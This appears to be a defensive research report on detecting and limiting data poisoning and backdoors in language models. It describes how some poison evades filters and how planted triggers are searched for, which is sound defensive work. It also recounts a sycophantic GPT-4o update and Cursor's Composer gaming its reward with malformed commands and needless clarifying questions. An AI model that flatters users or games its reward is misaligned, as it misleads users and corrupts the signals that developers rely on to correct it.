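Suppose the ordinary variance is 1 in every direction, 5% of the examples are poisoned, and the distance d between the honest and poisoned averages is 11. The gap adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 121, or about 5.7, to the variance along the line between the two averages, so that line becomes the leading direction. The overall average lies 0.55 from the honest average and 10.45 from the poisoned one. An example's score is its squared distance from the overall average along this line, so an example at the centre of the honest group scores about 0.3 and one at the centre of the poisoned group scores about 109.

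With only 0.25% poison and the same distance, the gap adds just 0.3, which a large difference between honest examples could easily exceed. Tran and colleagues proved that the score separates the two groups reliably if d² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the ordinary variance in any direction. This means d must be about 11 times σ at 5% poison and about 49 times σ at 0.25%. The method may still work with a smaller gap, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. This is a problem for large services, because 250 poisoned examples are 5% of 5,000 but only 0.25% of 100,000.

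Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of about 5,000. They then removed the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as they had added, and retrained the model. In the eight main tests with 250 poisoned images, this removed all of the poison four times and left 57 poisoned images in the worst case. Even in that case, retraining reduced the attack's success rate from 74.2% to 2%, close to the 1.2% error rate of a model trained without poison. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into a single class to make the clean images more varied.

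Removing 375 examples to catch 250 means that at least a third of the deleted data is good. The developer also has to guess the largest plausible amount of poison in advance, and the method deletes the same number of examples even when the data contains no poison.

In source code, the strongest direction did not always separate the poison from the clean examples, so *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) measured each example along the 10 leading directions and combined the results.

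### GradSentry

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each example without comparing its representation with any other. They use its gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model's parameters. Their method has four steps:

1. **Compute the gradient.** The model processes one example, and the software calculates the gradient for its final layer, which turns internal representations into word probabilities. The result is a large grid of numbers. To save time, the software keeps only an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns.
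2. **Find the singular values.** The software breaks the grid down into separate patterns of change. Each pattern has a singular value, which measures its strength, and the software keeps the 16 largest.
3. **Calculate their entropy.** Dividing each singular value by their total gives shares that add up to 1. The entropy is −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …), where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares. It is low when one pattern dominates and high when the shares are even. Dividing by log 16, the maximum, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.
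4. **Set a threshold.** The software draws a smooth curve of all the scores and looks for a peak of clean examples near 0 and a peak of poisoned ones near 1. It puts the threshold at the lowest point between them and removes everything above it. If the curve does not have two clear peaks, the threshold is 0.7.

With two singular values, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.325, while shares of 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of 0.693. Dividing by log 2 converts these to 0.47 and 1 on the scale from 0 to 1.

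Zhao, Xu and colleagues suggest that a clean example mostly strengthens what the model already does, so its gradient is concentrated in a few patterns. A poisoned example teaches both an ordinary answer and a link between the trigger and the planted behaviour, which spreads the gradient out.

GradSentry was tested on four question-answering datasets with 3,401 to 5,000 training examples each. The attacks used four kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed sentence, words placed in different parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. The main tests used Llama-2-7B with 10% of the examples poisoned. The table compares GradSentry with GraCeFul, an earlier method that clusters gradients. The ranges cover the four attacks, and the last two columns come from a separate test on data with no poison.

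| Dataset | GradSentry recall | GradSentry F1 | GraCeFul recall | GraCeFul F1 | Clean data GradSentry kept | Clean data GraCeFul kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 0.70–0.73 | 89–90% | 0.94–0.95 | 89.4% | 52.5% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 99.9% | 95.7% |
| CoQA | 100% | 1.00 | 99–100% | 1.00 | 99.9% | 77.6% |
| Natural Questions | 100% | 0.97–0.98 | 98–100% | 0.99–1.00 | 99.4% | 91.7% |

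GradSentry caught every poisoned example, and none of the backdoors worked after filtering. On WebQA, though, more than 40% of the examples it removed were clean. GraCeFul missed about a tenth of the poisoned examples on that dataset, but those were too few to plant the backdoor.

GradSentry also kept its perfect recall with anywhere from 1% to 90% of the data poisoned. Clustering methods did badly at both extremes, because a few poisoned examples may not form their own cluster, and a poisoned majority looks like the normal data.

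False alarms could still be a problem on a large service. Suppose 250 of 100,000 contributions are poisoned and GradSentry catches them all. At its false positive rate on clean FreebaseQA data, it would also remove about 60 good examples. At its rate on WebQA, it would remove about 10,600, and its precision would be 2%.

GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a model with 7 billion parameters. It took 99 to 209 seconds for each dataset in the main tests, compared with 194 to 584 seconds for GraCeFul. At GradSentry's speed, a million examples would take 6 to 14 hours on similar hardware, which is practical for a company that trains its own models, though larger models would take longer.

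The poison in these tests was rather conspicuous. In all four attacks, every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click a malicious link, which a search for repeated phrases would probably have found. Recall stayed at 100% when the researchers tried an attacker who knew about GradSentry and padded the poison with ordinary content, but the poisoned answers still contained the link. They did not test an attacker who designs examples to get a low entropy score, and they tested only supervised fine-tuning, so the results provide little evidence about poisoned ratings.

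### When poison is less surprising than clean text

Surprise and loss filters assume that poison is hard to predict. In October 2026, Wu, Hong and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* that it can instead be easy to predict. They studied attackers who offer developers data that improves a model's score on a benchmark, or standard test, while planting a backdoor. In two of their three tasks, the trigger was a topic instead of an odd word, so the poisoned prompts could be ordinary text about that topic.

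They compared equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples and allowed each filter to flag at most 5% of the clean ones. The perplexity filter scored the prompts. The loss filter scored the responses after two epochs of training, as Wan and colleagues had done. The table's AUROC is the chance that a filter gives a random poisoned example a higher score than a random clean one. It is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for guessing.

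| Dataset | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Poison caught by perplexity | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 24.7 | 20.7 | 2.8% | 0.414 | 0.029 |
| TweetEval (tweets) | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0% | 0.098 | 0.000 |
| FalseReject (harmless questions on sensitive subjects) | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0% | 0.084 | 0.000 |

Flagging 5% of the examples at random would have caught about 5% of the poison, so the perplexity filter did worse than chance. The loss filter did even worse. On two datasets, it ranked practically every clean example as more suspicious than every poisoned one. A likely reason is that the poisoned examples within each task all taught the same simple response, which the model learned quickly, while the clean examples required many different answers.

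An AUROC near 0 means the score separates the two groups very well but in the wrong direction. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that removing the least surprising examples might therefore help. In their data, a reversed loss filter would have been almost perfect. On MMLU, however, a reversed perplexity filter would have ranked a poisoned example as more suspicious than a clean one only 59% of the time, little better than guessing.

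The larger difficulty is knowing when to reverse the filter. After two epochs, Wan and colleagues' poison had high loss, while Wu and colleagues' had low loss. Whether poison has high or low loss seems to depend on how much of it there is, how consistent it is and how quickly the model learns it, and a developer who has not found the poison knows none of these things. The honest examples with the lowest loss are also often the most typical, such as common questions with standard answers, so a reversed filter would delete much of the data on which accuracy matters most. Removing both extremes would delete twice as much good data, and an attacker could still design poison with mid-range loss.

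### A test on crowdsourced data

In September 2026, Furukawa and Oprea ran ten tests of four filters against an attack that makes a model leak other users' data. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones from a mathematics dataset. Three of the filters were anomaly detectors, which learn what most of the texts look like and flag those that differ. The researchers ran each detector on the prompts, on the responses and on both together. The fourth was a language model that judged whether each example was relevant, safe and respectful of privacy.

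They compared the results by F1 score, which is calculated as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best result came from running a detector called CVDD on the responses alone, with a precision of 36.9%, a recall of 38.8%, and an F1 of 0.378. Of the other nine tests, five found no poison and four had an F1 below 0.14. The language model had a precision of 1.7%, about the same as picking examples at random.

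The researchers set the anomaly detectors to flag 2% of the data, roughly the true share of poison, which a real developer would not know. Even so, the best detector would have left about 60 of the 100 poisoned examples in place. In a separate experiment on the same dataset, 50 poisoned examples were enough to make one model reveal 8.8% of other contributors' questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%.

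Furukawa and Oprea did not test spectral signatures or GradSentry, which use information from inside the model and might have done better. But GradSentry's perfect recall may not carry over to Furukawa and Oprea's poisoned examples, which looked like ordinary questions and answers and had no repeated malicious link. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that one kind of poison survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, including clustering and spectral signatures. They recommend auditing the trained model as well.

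## Limiting the harm of poison that filters miss

If an attack needs n poisoned examples in the training data and the filter has recall r, the attacker has to submit about

n / (1 − r)

examples. For the 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, that means 25,000 submissions at 99% recall and 250,000 at 99.9%. A better filter makes the attack more expensive, but only perfect recall would make it impossible.

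Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, apply this to a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. They assume that 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each, about 287,000 tokens in total, are enough to poison the model. If a filter removes 99.9% of the poison, the attacker would have to plant 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the training text. The arithmetic is correct, but Souly and colleagues give an average length of 1,680 tokens per document, which raises the total to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042%. Both shares are tiny, but the attacker would still have to get 250,000 documents into the sources the developer collects from.

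Other assumptions matter more than the document length. The model in the calculation is almost 400 times the size of any that Souly and colleagues trained, so nobody knows whether 250 documents would still be enough. The calculation also treats every poisoned document as equally likely to be caught. A filter with 99% recall overall may miss one style of poison completely, and an attacker who finds that style needs only 250 documents. Banerjee and Aarne also point out that they assumed no false positives. A false positive rate of 1% would remove a trillion tokens of good text.

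If a filter catches 99% of poisoned examples, an attacker who gets 250 through also leaves 24,750 among the rejected ones, where a developer may notice the pattern and search for the rest. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples to check that the filters still catch them. This would expose a broken or sabotaged filter, but wouldn't reveal that a filter misses unfamiliar kinds of poison.

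### Capping each contributor's influence

A cap on how many examples one account can supply forces an attacker to open more accounts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* includes a formula for the cost of manipulating a chatbot ranking. The part that also applies to training data is

cost = (N / m, rounded up) × price of an account + N × cost of each action

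where N is the number of actions the attack needs and m is the cap. Without a cap, one account is enough. With a cap of 10, an attacker who has to submit 25,000 examples needs 2,500 accounts.

That figure holds only if the developer applies the cap before the filter. If the developer filters first and then keeps up to 10 surviving examples from each account, an attacker can submit 1,000 poisoned examples from each account and expect 10 to survive, so 25 accounts are enough.

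The leaderboard researchers suggest setting the cap from honest users' normal activity, for example at the median. For training data, a cap that low would discard some data from nearly half of the users, so a developer might choose a higher one. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to privacy methods, notes that capping is simple when each example belongs to one person, because the developer can choose each user's examples separately. Capping is harder when an example has several authors, like a group chat. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, tested ways of choosing examples so that no author exceeds the cap. A simple greedy method did about as well as its more elaborate variants in most settings.

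Per-account caps do little against attacks that need few examples. Furukawa and Oprea's data-leaking attack worked with 50 examples, which five accounts could supply under a cap of 10 each. The leaderboard researchers also concede that a rich attacker could hire many real people.

Capping the number of examples does not always limit their effect. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examined methods that learn from people with different preferences. In one proof, a single labeller exaggerates a preference about something that none of the labellers cares about, and the resulting model can be almost arbitrarily bad. This is a worst case, and real labellers may never come close to it.

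Differential privacy limits influence more directly. The developer restricts how much any one person's data can change the model and adds random noise, so that the model would come out much the same without that person. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) derives how many malicious users a classifier can tolerate. Leaving out a small correction term, the number must be below

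K = ln(F₁ / F₂) / (2ε)

where F₁ and F₂ are the classifier's average confidence in its first and second choices, and ε is the privacy setting, with smaller values meaning stronger privacy. If the confidences are 90% and 10% and ε is 1, K is 1.1, so the answer is safe from one malicious user. If ε is 0.1, it is safe from 10. Guaranteed protection against 250 would require an ε of about 0.004, which would probably take so much noise that the model learned very little.

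*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) found that the protection from differentially private training weakened as attackers poisoned more examples, but that real attacks did less damage than the theoretical guarantee allowed. Backdoors may be harder to stop. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which differentially private training gave some protection against other poisoning attacks but had unpromising results against backdoors.

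### Partition voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself, so adding one example never moves another to a different part. One added example can therefore change only one model and one vote.

Suppose 101 models vote on whether a message is safe, and the result is 80 to 21. Each vote that an attacker flips lowers the majority's count by one and raises the minority's by one. After 29 flips the result is 51 to 50, and after 30 it is 50 to 51, so the attacker has to corrupt at least 30 parts of the training data to change the outcome. In general, the vote can tolerate changes numbering up to half the margin, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties.

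The guarantee is measured in added and removed examples. Altering an existing example counts as one removal and one addition, because the altered version may land in a different part. The vote above can therefore tolerate only 14 alterations.

The guarantee also assumes that a single bad example can control a model completely. If an attacker scattered 250 examples at random over the 101 parts, about 93 parts would receive at least one, and the guarantee would no longer apply. But most of the models would be trained on only a few poisoned examples. If learning a backdoor takes many more than that, most models would not learn it, and the attacker would have to supply enough poison for dozens of models instead of one. A developer could also put all of an account's data in the same part, so that no account could affect more than one vote.

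*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the method protects against backdoors as well as attacks without a trigger. How much it protects depends on the task. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the classification of at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training examples when the images were handwritten digits, but against only nine when they were small colour photographs.

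Text is harder still because changing one word of an answer changes the context for every later word, as Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. The models therefore have to vote on each token before any of them can continue. Voting on whole phrases reduces the waiting, but the votes scatter over different wordings and the margins shrink.

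In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of choosing software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples to make the system choose a different tool. But an answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running all the models at once would remove the delay but require far more hardware. A version that trained only the last three layers was about six times faster, but its accuracy fell from 67% to 54%.

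A smaller number of models may be more practical. Ghitu and Wicker split a preference dataset into 20 parts, trained a model on each, and poisoned 10% of the data. The attack's highest success rate, 48.9% on a single model, fell to 5.7% with voting. The formal guarantee was much weaker. With basic voting, it covered an average of about six tokens of an answer if the attacker could change one example, and half a token or less for nine examples. All the models started from the same pretrained model, so voting would not remove a backdoor already in it.

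### Preference training that tolerates flipped votes

In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai proposed a defence for DPO that needs less computation in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. It protects against an attacker who swaps the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs.

Their method starts from what one swap does to the gradient. They describe each answer with a fixed list of numbers. Let v be the preferred answer's list minus the rejected answer's, and let p be the probability that the model, as DPO measures it, currently gives to the labelled preference. An honest pair moves the model towards v with strength β(1 − p), where β is a setting that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. A flipped pair moves it away from v with strength βp. The difference between the two is

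β(1 − p)v + βpv = βv

If β is 1 and p is 0.7, the honest pair pulls with a strength of 0.3 and the flipped pair pushes the opposite way with a strength of 0.7. If p is 0.9, the strengths are 0.1 and 0.9. The total is 1 in both cases, so the damage from a flip does not depend on what the model has already learned. The length of v is also the same whichever answer is labeled as preferred. A developer can therefore calculate before training how much harm each pair could do, without knowing which pairs an attacker has flipped.

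*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, uses this fact to find the minimum number of flips an attacker needs. One flip can shift the total gradient by at most 2β, so if the honest data pulls against the attacker's goal with total strength G, the attacker needs at least G / 2β flips. When little of the honest data bears on the attacker's goal, G is small and this minimum gives little protection.

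The defence has two versions. In the first, the developer picks an upper limit K on the number of flips and removes the K pairs with the highest potential impact. In the second, the developer keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. The pair ranked r, counting from the highest impact, gets a weight of

exp(−(K + 1 − r) / τ)

where τ controls how gradual the change is. In the main experiments, K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000, so the top pair kept about 9% of its weight and pairs near the cut-off kept almost all of theirs.

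Suppose an attacker flips 100 of 10,000 pairs. If the 100 highest-impact pairs have an impact of 1.8 each, the attacker can shift the average gradient by up to 0.018. If the next-highest impact is 1.0, trimming the top 100 pairs lowers that limit to 100 × 1.0 / 9,900, or about 0.010. But losing honest pairs also shifts the gradient, by up to 0.028 under the researchers' general formula. The total guaranteed limit is then 0.038, which is worse than the 0.018 with no defence. The general formula never gives a smaller limit than that of ordinary DPO. Trimming helps only if the removed pairs would have taught the model much the same as the rest.

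The guarantee holds only if K is at least the true number of flips and training stays within a limited distance of its starting point. It also covers only a simple type of model whose description of each answer never changes. When a language model is trained in full, that description changes, and the effect of a flip generally changes with it.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 160,000 preference pairs, with 30% of them flipped. They scored each model by how far its output probabilities differed from those of a model trained on clean data, with 0 meaning no difference. When the attacker flipped the highest-impact pairs, the score was 0.155 with ordinary DPO, 0.064 with reduced weights and 0.018 with the pairs removed. This was an ideal case, because the defence removed exactly the pairs that the attacker had flipped.

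Trimming helped much less against an attacker who chose pairs to reach a particular goal. In that test the researchers also penalised the model for moving away from its starting point. The score was 0.130 with the penalty alone and 0.118 with both.

Removing pairs can discard a lot of honest data. If the attacker had flipped 30% of the pairs at random, removing 48,000 would have discarded about 33,600 honest pairs and left the flipped share at 30%. In tests on three datasets, the versions with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of the labels were flipped, but with fewer flips the defence could do more harm than the attack. Hillel and colleagues' fake news attack used about 1% poison, well below that range.

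The lost data may also come disproportionately from minority groups. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that other defences meant to remove suspicious examples also removed examples from these groups. In one case, a measure of how well the model served them fell from 55% to 41%. Methods that give minority examples more weight also amplified the poison, and raised one attack's success rate from 0% to more than 97%.

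### Rewards that a program can check

Yang and colleagues note that developers use human preferences when a reward is hard to specify. The reward is easy to specify for some tasks, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution, run code against tests, or check each step of a formal proof. The developer then rewards the model for passing these checks, so there are no human preference labels for an attacker to poison.

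An attacker can still target the other inputs. If users supply the problems, known answers or tests, a wrong answer or a missing test can cause training to reward the wrong behaviour. The check also has to cover the property the developer cares about. In Hillel and colleagues' experiment on insecure code, the secure and insecure versions both did what the user asked for, so both would have passed tests of whether the program worked. A developer would have needed a separate security test. A checkable reward also may not remove a backdoor the model learned earlier.

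Many chatbot requests have no such check. No program can settle whether advice is wise, whether a joke is funny, whether a condolence letter has the right tone, or whether the model should have refused a borderline request. Another language model can score these responses, but its scores depend on its own training data. A developer can use program checks for mathematics and code, and save the more expensive protections for tasks that depend on human judgement.

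### Testing the trained model

A developer can give the new model and its predecessor the same prompts and look for differences that the training should not have caused. The developer should keep these prompts out of training and prevent users from adding to them, because otherwise an attacker could poison the test too.

Ordinary tests are poor at finding backdoors. If a trigger appears in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary prompts, a test with 1,000 prompts has less than a 10% chance of including it. General ability scores may not reveal a backdoor either. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors and found that their average scores on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of those of clean models trained in the same way. Scores on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, moved by up to 10%. Backdoors that suppressed refusals lowered the score,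 and those that made the model negative about a subject raised it. A developer could watch for such changes, but would usually have only the previous release for comparison, and its score may differ for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

Hughes and colleagues also tested whether a defender could find the trigger itself in models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender had the model's parameters and knew which behaviour to worry about, but had no training data or clean copy of the model.

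The most successful method took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, plus the real trigger, inserted each into about 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. The method needs about 3.6 million responses for each combination. It also works only if the trigger is on the list, and in these tests the researchers had added it themselves.

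Three other methods used gradients to build a trigger from scratch. None recovered the planted trigger, and they instead produced general jailbreaks that nobody had planted.

Jailbreaks also make the simple search less useful. In one model trained to label harmful requests as safe, the real trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random candidates also produced the wrong label, so its rank did little to set it apart. In another combination, the trigger ranked 345th. The researchers could rule out most of these jailbreaks with a second measurement, which estimates how closely the input is linked to the parameters behind the model's normal behaviour. Planted triggers weakened that link more than most jailbreaks did. A model that so many random strings can jailbreak is suspicious even if the search doesn't find the trigger.

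Some triggers are a topic or a group of related phrases rather than a fixed string. The researchers trained one backdoor on phrases referring to Joe Biden, and in one model the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, up to 97% of the time. Such a backdoor is easier to discover, since a defender only has to try something close to the trigger, but its exact trigger is harder to identify. Another backdoor made the model negative about one famous person whenever a conversation concerned him. A defender who did not already suspect that person would not know what to search for.

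A backdoor still has to be removed after it is found, and Hughes and colleagues tried to do this by deleting parts of the models. Deleting half of one type of component cut the success rate of refusal-suppressing backdoors from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made models negative were harder to remove. Deleting 90% left the models no better than chance on the knowledge test, while the backdoor's success rate rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%.

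### Records of origin and rollback

A more reliable repair is to restore a version of the model from before it was poisoned and retrain from there without the bad data. To do that, the developer has to know where each example came from and which versions were trained on it.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record the source and date of web data, the model that produced any synthetic data, and every filter and change they apply. They also recommend keeping a signed record of each saved version of the model, with its data sources, training settings and test results. Developers can use the signatures to detect later changes to a version. Automated tests on every saved version, which Banerjee and Aarne also recommend, would help developers find when a problem first appeared.

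For user-provided data, the record could contain a pseudonym for the contributor, the date, the filter scores and the training runs that used the example. If a developer discovers that 40 corrections from one account are poisoned, they can use the records to find the account's other contributions and the first training run that used any of them. The developer can then restore the last version saved before that run, remove the account's data, and repeat the later training. If the developer uses partition voting and assigns all of an account's data to the same part, only one of the models would need retraining.

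Fast update cycles make poisoning harder to undo. At Cursor's pace of about five hours per update, a month of continuous training would produce more than 140 versions. If the poison entered at the start of the month, the developer would have to repeat all of that training or give up what the model had learned from honest users since then.

The poison may also have spread to other models. Meta, for example, trains on replies that its own models generate, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass hidden behaviour to its successors through such data. The developer would then have to remove the original contributor's examples and also find and replace the replies that the poisoned models generated.

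Banerjee and Aarne say that storing the full state of training at every step would probably take too much space. Saving a version before each new batch of user data takes less space and still allows rollback. But training is partly random, so retraining from a saved version may not produce exactly the same model, and the developer has to test the replacement as if it were new.

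## How closely to monitor a newly launched system

Rollback is easier the sooner a developer notices a problem. How soon they notice depends on four choices: what share of incoming data people read, how long data waits before training, how often the developer updates the model, and when the developer relaxes the controls used in the first weeks. A cautious developer might have people read a tenth of all contributions, hold everything for a month before training, and release a new version each quarter. At the other extreme, a developer might have people read almost nothing and use an afternoon's conversations to train the version released that evening.

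Microsoft's Tay, Cursor's coding model and a 2025 update to ChatGPT all went wrong in ways their developers had not planned for. Hostile users were clearly involved only in Tay's case.

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as an entertainment chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24. Within a day it had denied the Holocaust and posted racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. In its public account, Microsoft did not say that users had corrupted Tay through its training data, though people often cite Tay as proof that users can corrupt a model this way.

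Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) that the company had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot. He admitted that some users had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack, and that Microsoft had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". Vanian (2016) points out in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Lee did not say what the oversight was. In an earlier statement, quoted by Ingram (2016), Microsoft had blamed learning more directly: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." The statement did not identify any response that Tay had learned from users. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* blamed users for abusing Tay's "commenting skills", a vague phrase.

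The claim that Tay learned offensive language from its users is an inference. Users discovered that Tay would repeat a message on request, and many of the offensive tweets were simple repetition. According to one entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, outsiders don't know whether Microsoft built this ability in or Tay learned it. Another account in the database states as fact that Tay absorbed the trolls' language and later used it unprompted. It cites an innocent question about whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, which Tay answered with a garbled sentence about Hitler. But a chatbot could produce that sentence from the text it was built on, without having learned anything from users that day.

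The two explanations require different controls. If Tay only repeated what people told it to, screening its training data would not have prevented the tweets, and Microsoft needed a check on what the bot posted. If Tay learned within hours, holding each day's conversations until someone had reviewed a sample could have kept the abuse out of the model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal,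 which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports a simpler diagnosis from inside the company, that training had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked.

The tests before release looked good. OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back daily.

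Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss that problem. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because users seemed to like it.

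OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. That version, from late March, was also too sycophantic, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indicated when he said the last couple of updates had the problem. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

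This failure happened without an attacker, and reading the training data more closely might not have prevented it, because a sincere thumbs up on a flattering answer looks like any other sign of a satisfied user. The problem came from the combined effect of the ratings, and the people who noticed it before release did so by talking to the finished model.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

In each five-hour cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions and turns users' reactions into rewards. It releases the updated model only if automated tests show no significant decline.

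In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported A/B test results for Composer 1.5, the company's coding model. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and the researchers give no margins of error, but small gains can add up quickly when a company can update its model several times a day.

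Cursor had tried the approach earlier on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe an even faster cycle, in which releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

A simplified version of Tab's reward helps explain what later went wrong with Composer. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, its average reward is

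0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does better to stay silent whenever p is below 25%. Cursor wanted this, because bad suggestions distract people.

Cursor accidentally gave Composer a similar way out by discarding examples with malformed commands. In this kind of training, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. Suppose a good result earns 1 and a bad one −1. On a hard task where the model succeeds 20% of the time, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6. A malformed command gets 0, so training makes malformed commands more likely. On an easy task with an 80% success rate, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.6, so training favors honest attempts.

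Cursor fixed this by counting malformed commands as failures. In this example, a malformed command would then score −1, which is worse than the −0.6 for trying.

Composer also began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, but the reward did not discourage asking too many, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed because it was tracking that share, and changed the reward.

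Other filters could have the same side effect when a model trains on its own outputs. If a developer discards every conversation in which the model wrote something offensive, training never penalises the offensive replies. To teach the model to avoid them, the developer has to keep some of those conversations and mark them as failures.

### The case for heavy early monitoring

At launch, a system has no data on its users from which to calculate contributor scores like those tested on BlenderBot 3 users, and Tay's attackers arrived within hours. This argument for close monitoring at launch applies less to the GPT-4o update, because ChatGPT had been collecting data on its users for more than two years and the harmful ratings were probably sincere.

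Real users also expose gaps in filters and tests. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but not the kind that users carried out, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and Cursor's rule for discarding data had a loophole that its model learned to use.

Early mistakes can also shape later data. If users praise a model for flattering them, the next version trains on that praise. People who enjoy the flattery may also come back more often and supply more of the ratings, while people who dislike it leave. The higher daily return rate in OpenAI's A/B test is consistent with flattery bringing people back, but OpenAI withdrew the update too soon to show whether the cycle would continue. Cursor provides stronger evidence, because its discarding rule changed how Composer behaved, and that behaviour then produced the next round's data.

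GPT-4o was almost a year old in April 2025 and had already had several major updates, but the reward used in that month's update was new. A developer who monitors closely only in a product's first weeks would have stopped long before then. It makes more sense to restart close monitoring whenever the developer adds a source of data or changes how training uses it. OpenAI drew a similar lesson, that there is no such thing as a "small" launch, and said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

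### The case against it

Reviewing data takes a lot of labour. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so reading 0.1% of them, at 30 seconds each, would take about 3,300 hours a day, or more than 400 people working eight-hour shifts. Few services are that large, but reviewing a fixed share of requests takes more labour as a service grows.

Delay is a serious problem for Cursor but a minor one for most developers. Jackson and colleagues want each version to learn from its own behaviour, because training on older versions' data is harder and more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps. If Cursor held data for a week, every example would come from a model about 34 versions behind the current one. A developer that updates its model every few months would lose little by waiting a week.

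Review also lets strangers read users' private conversations and exposes reviewers to abuse. OpenAI noted in its account of the GPT-4o update that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In ToxicChat, 7.1% of the messages were toxic. At that rate, someone who read 12,000 random unfiltered messages would see about 850 toxic ones. Running the automatic filters first would spare reviewers most of these, and removing names and other identifying details would partly protect users' privacy.

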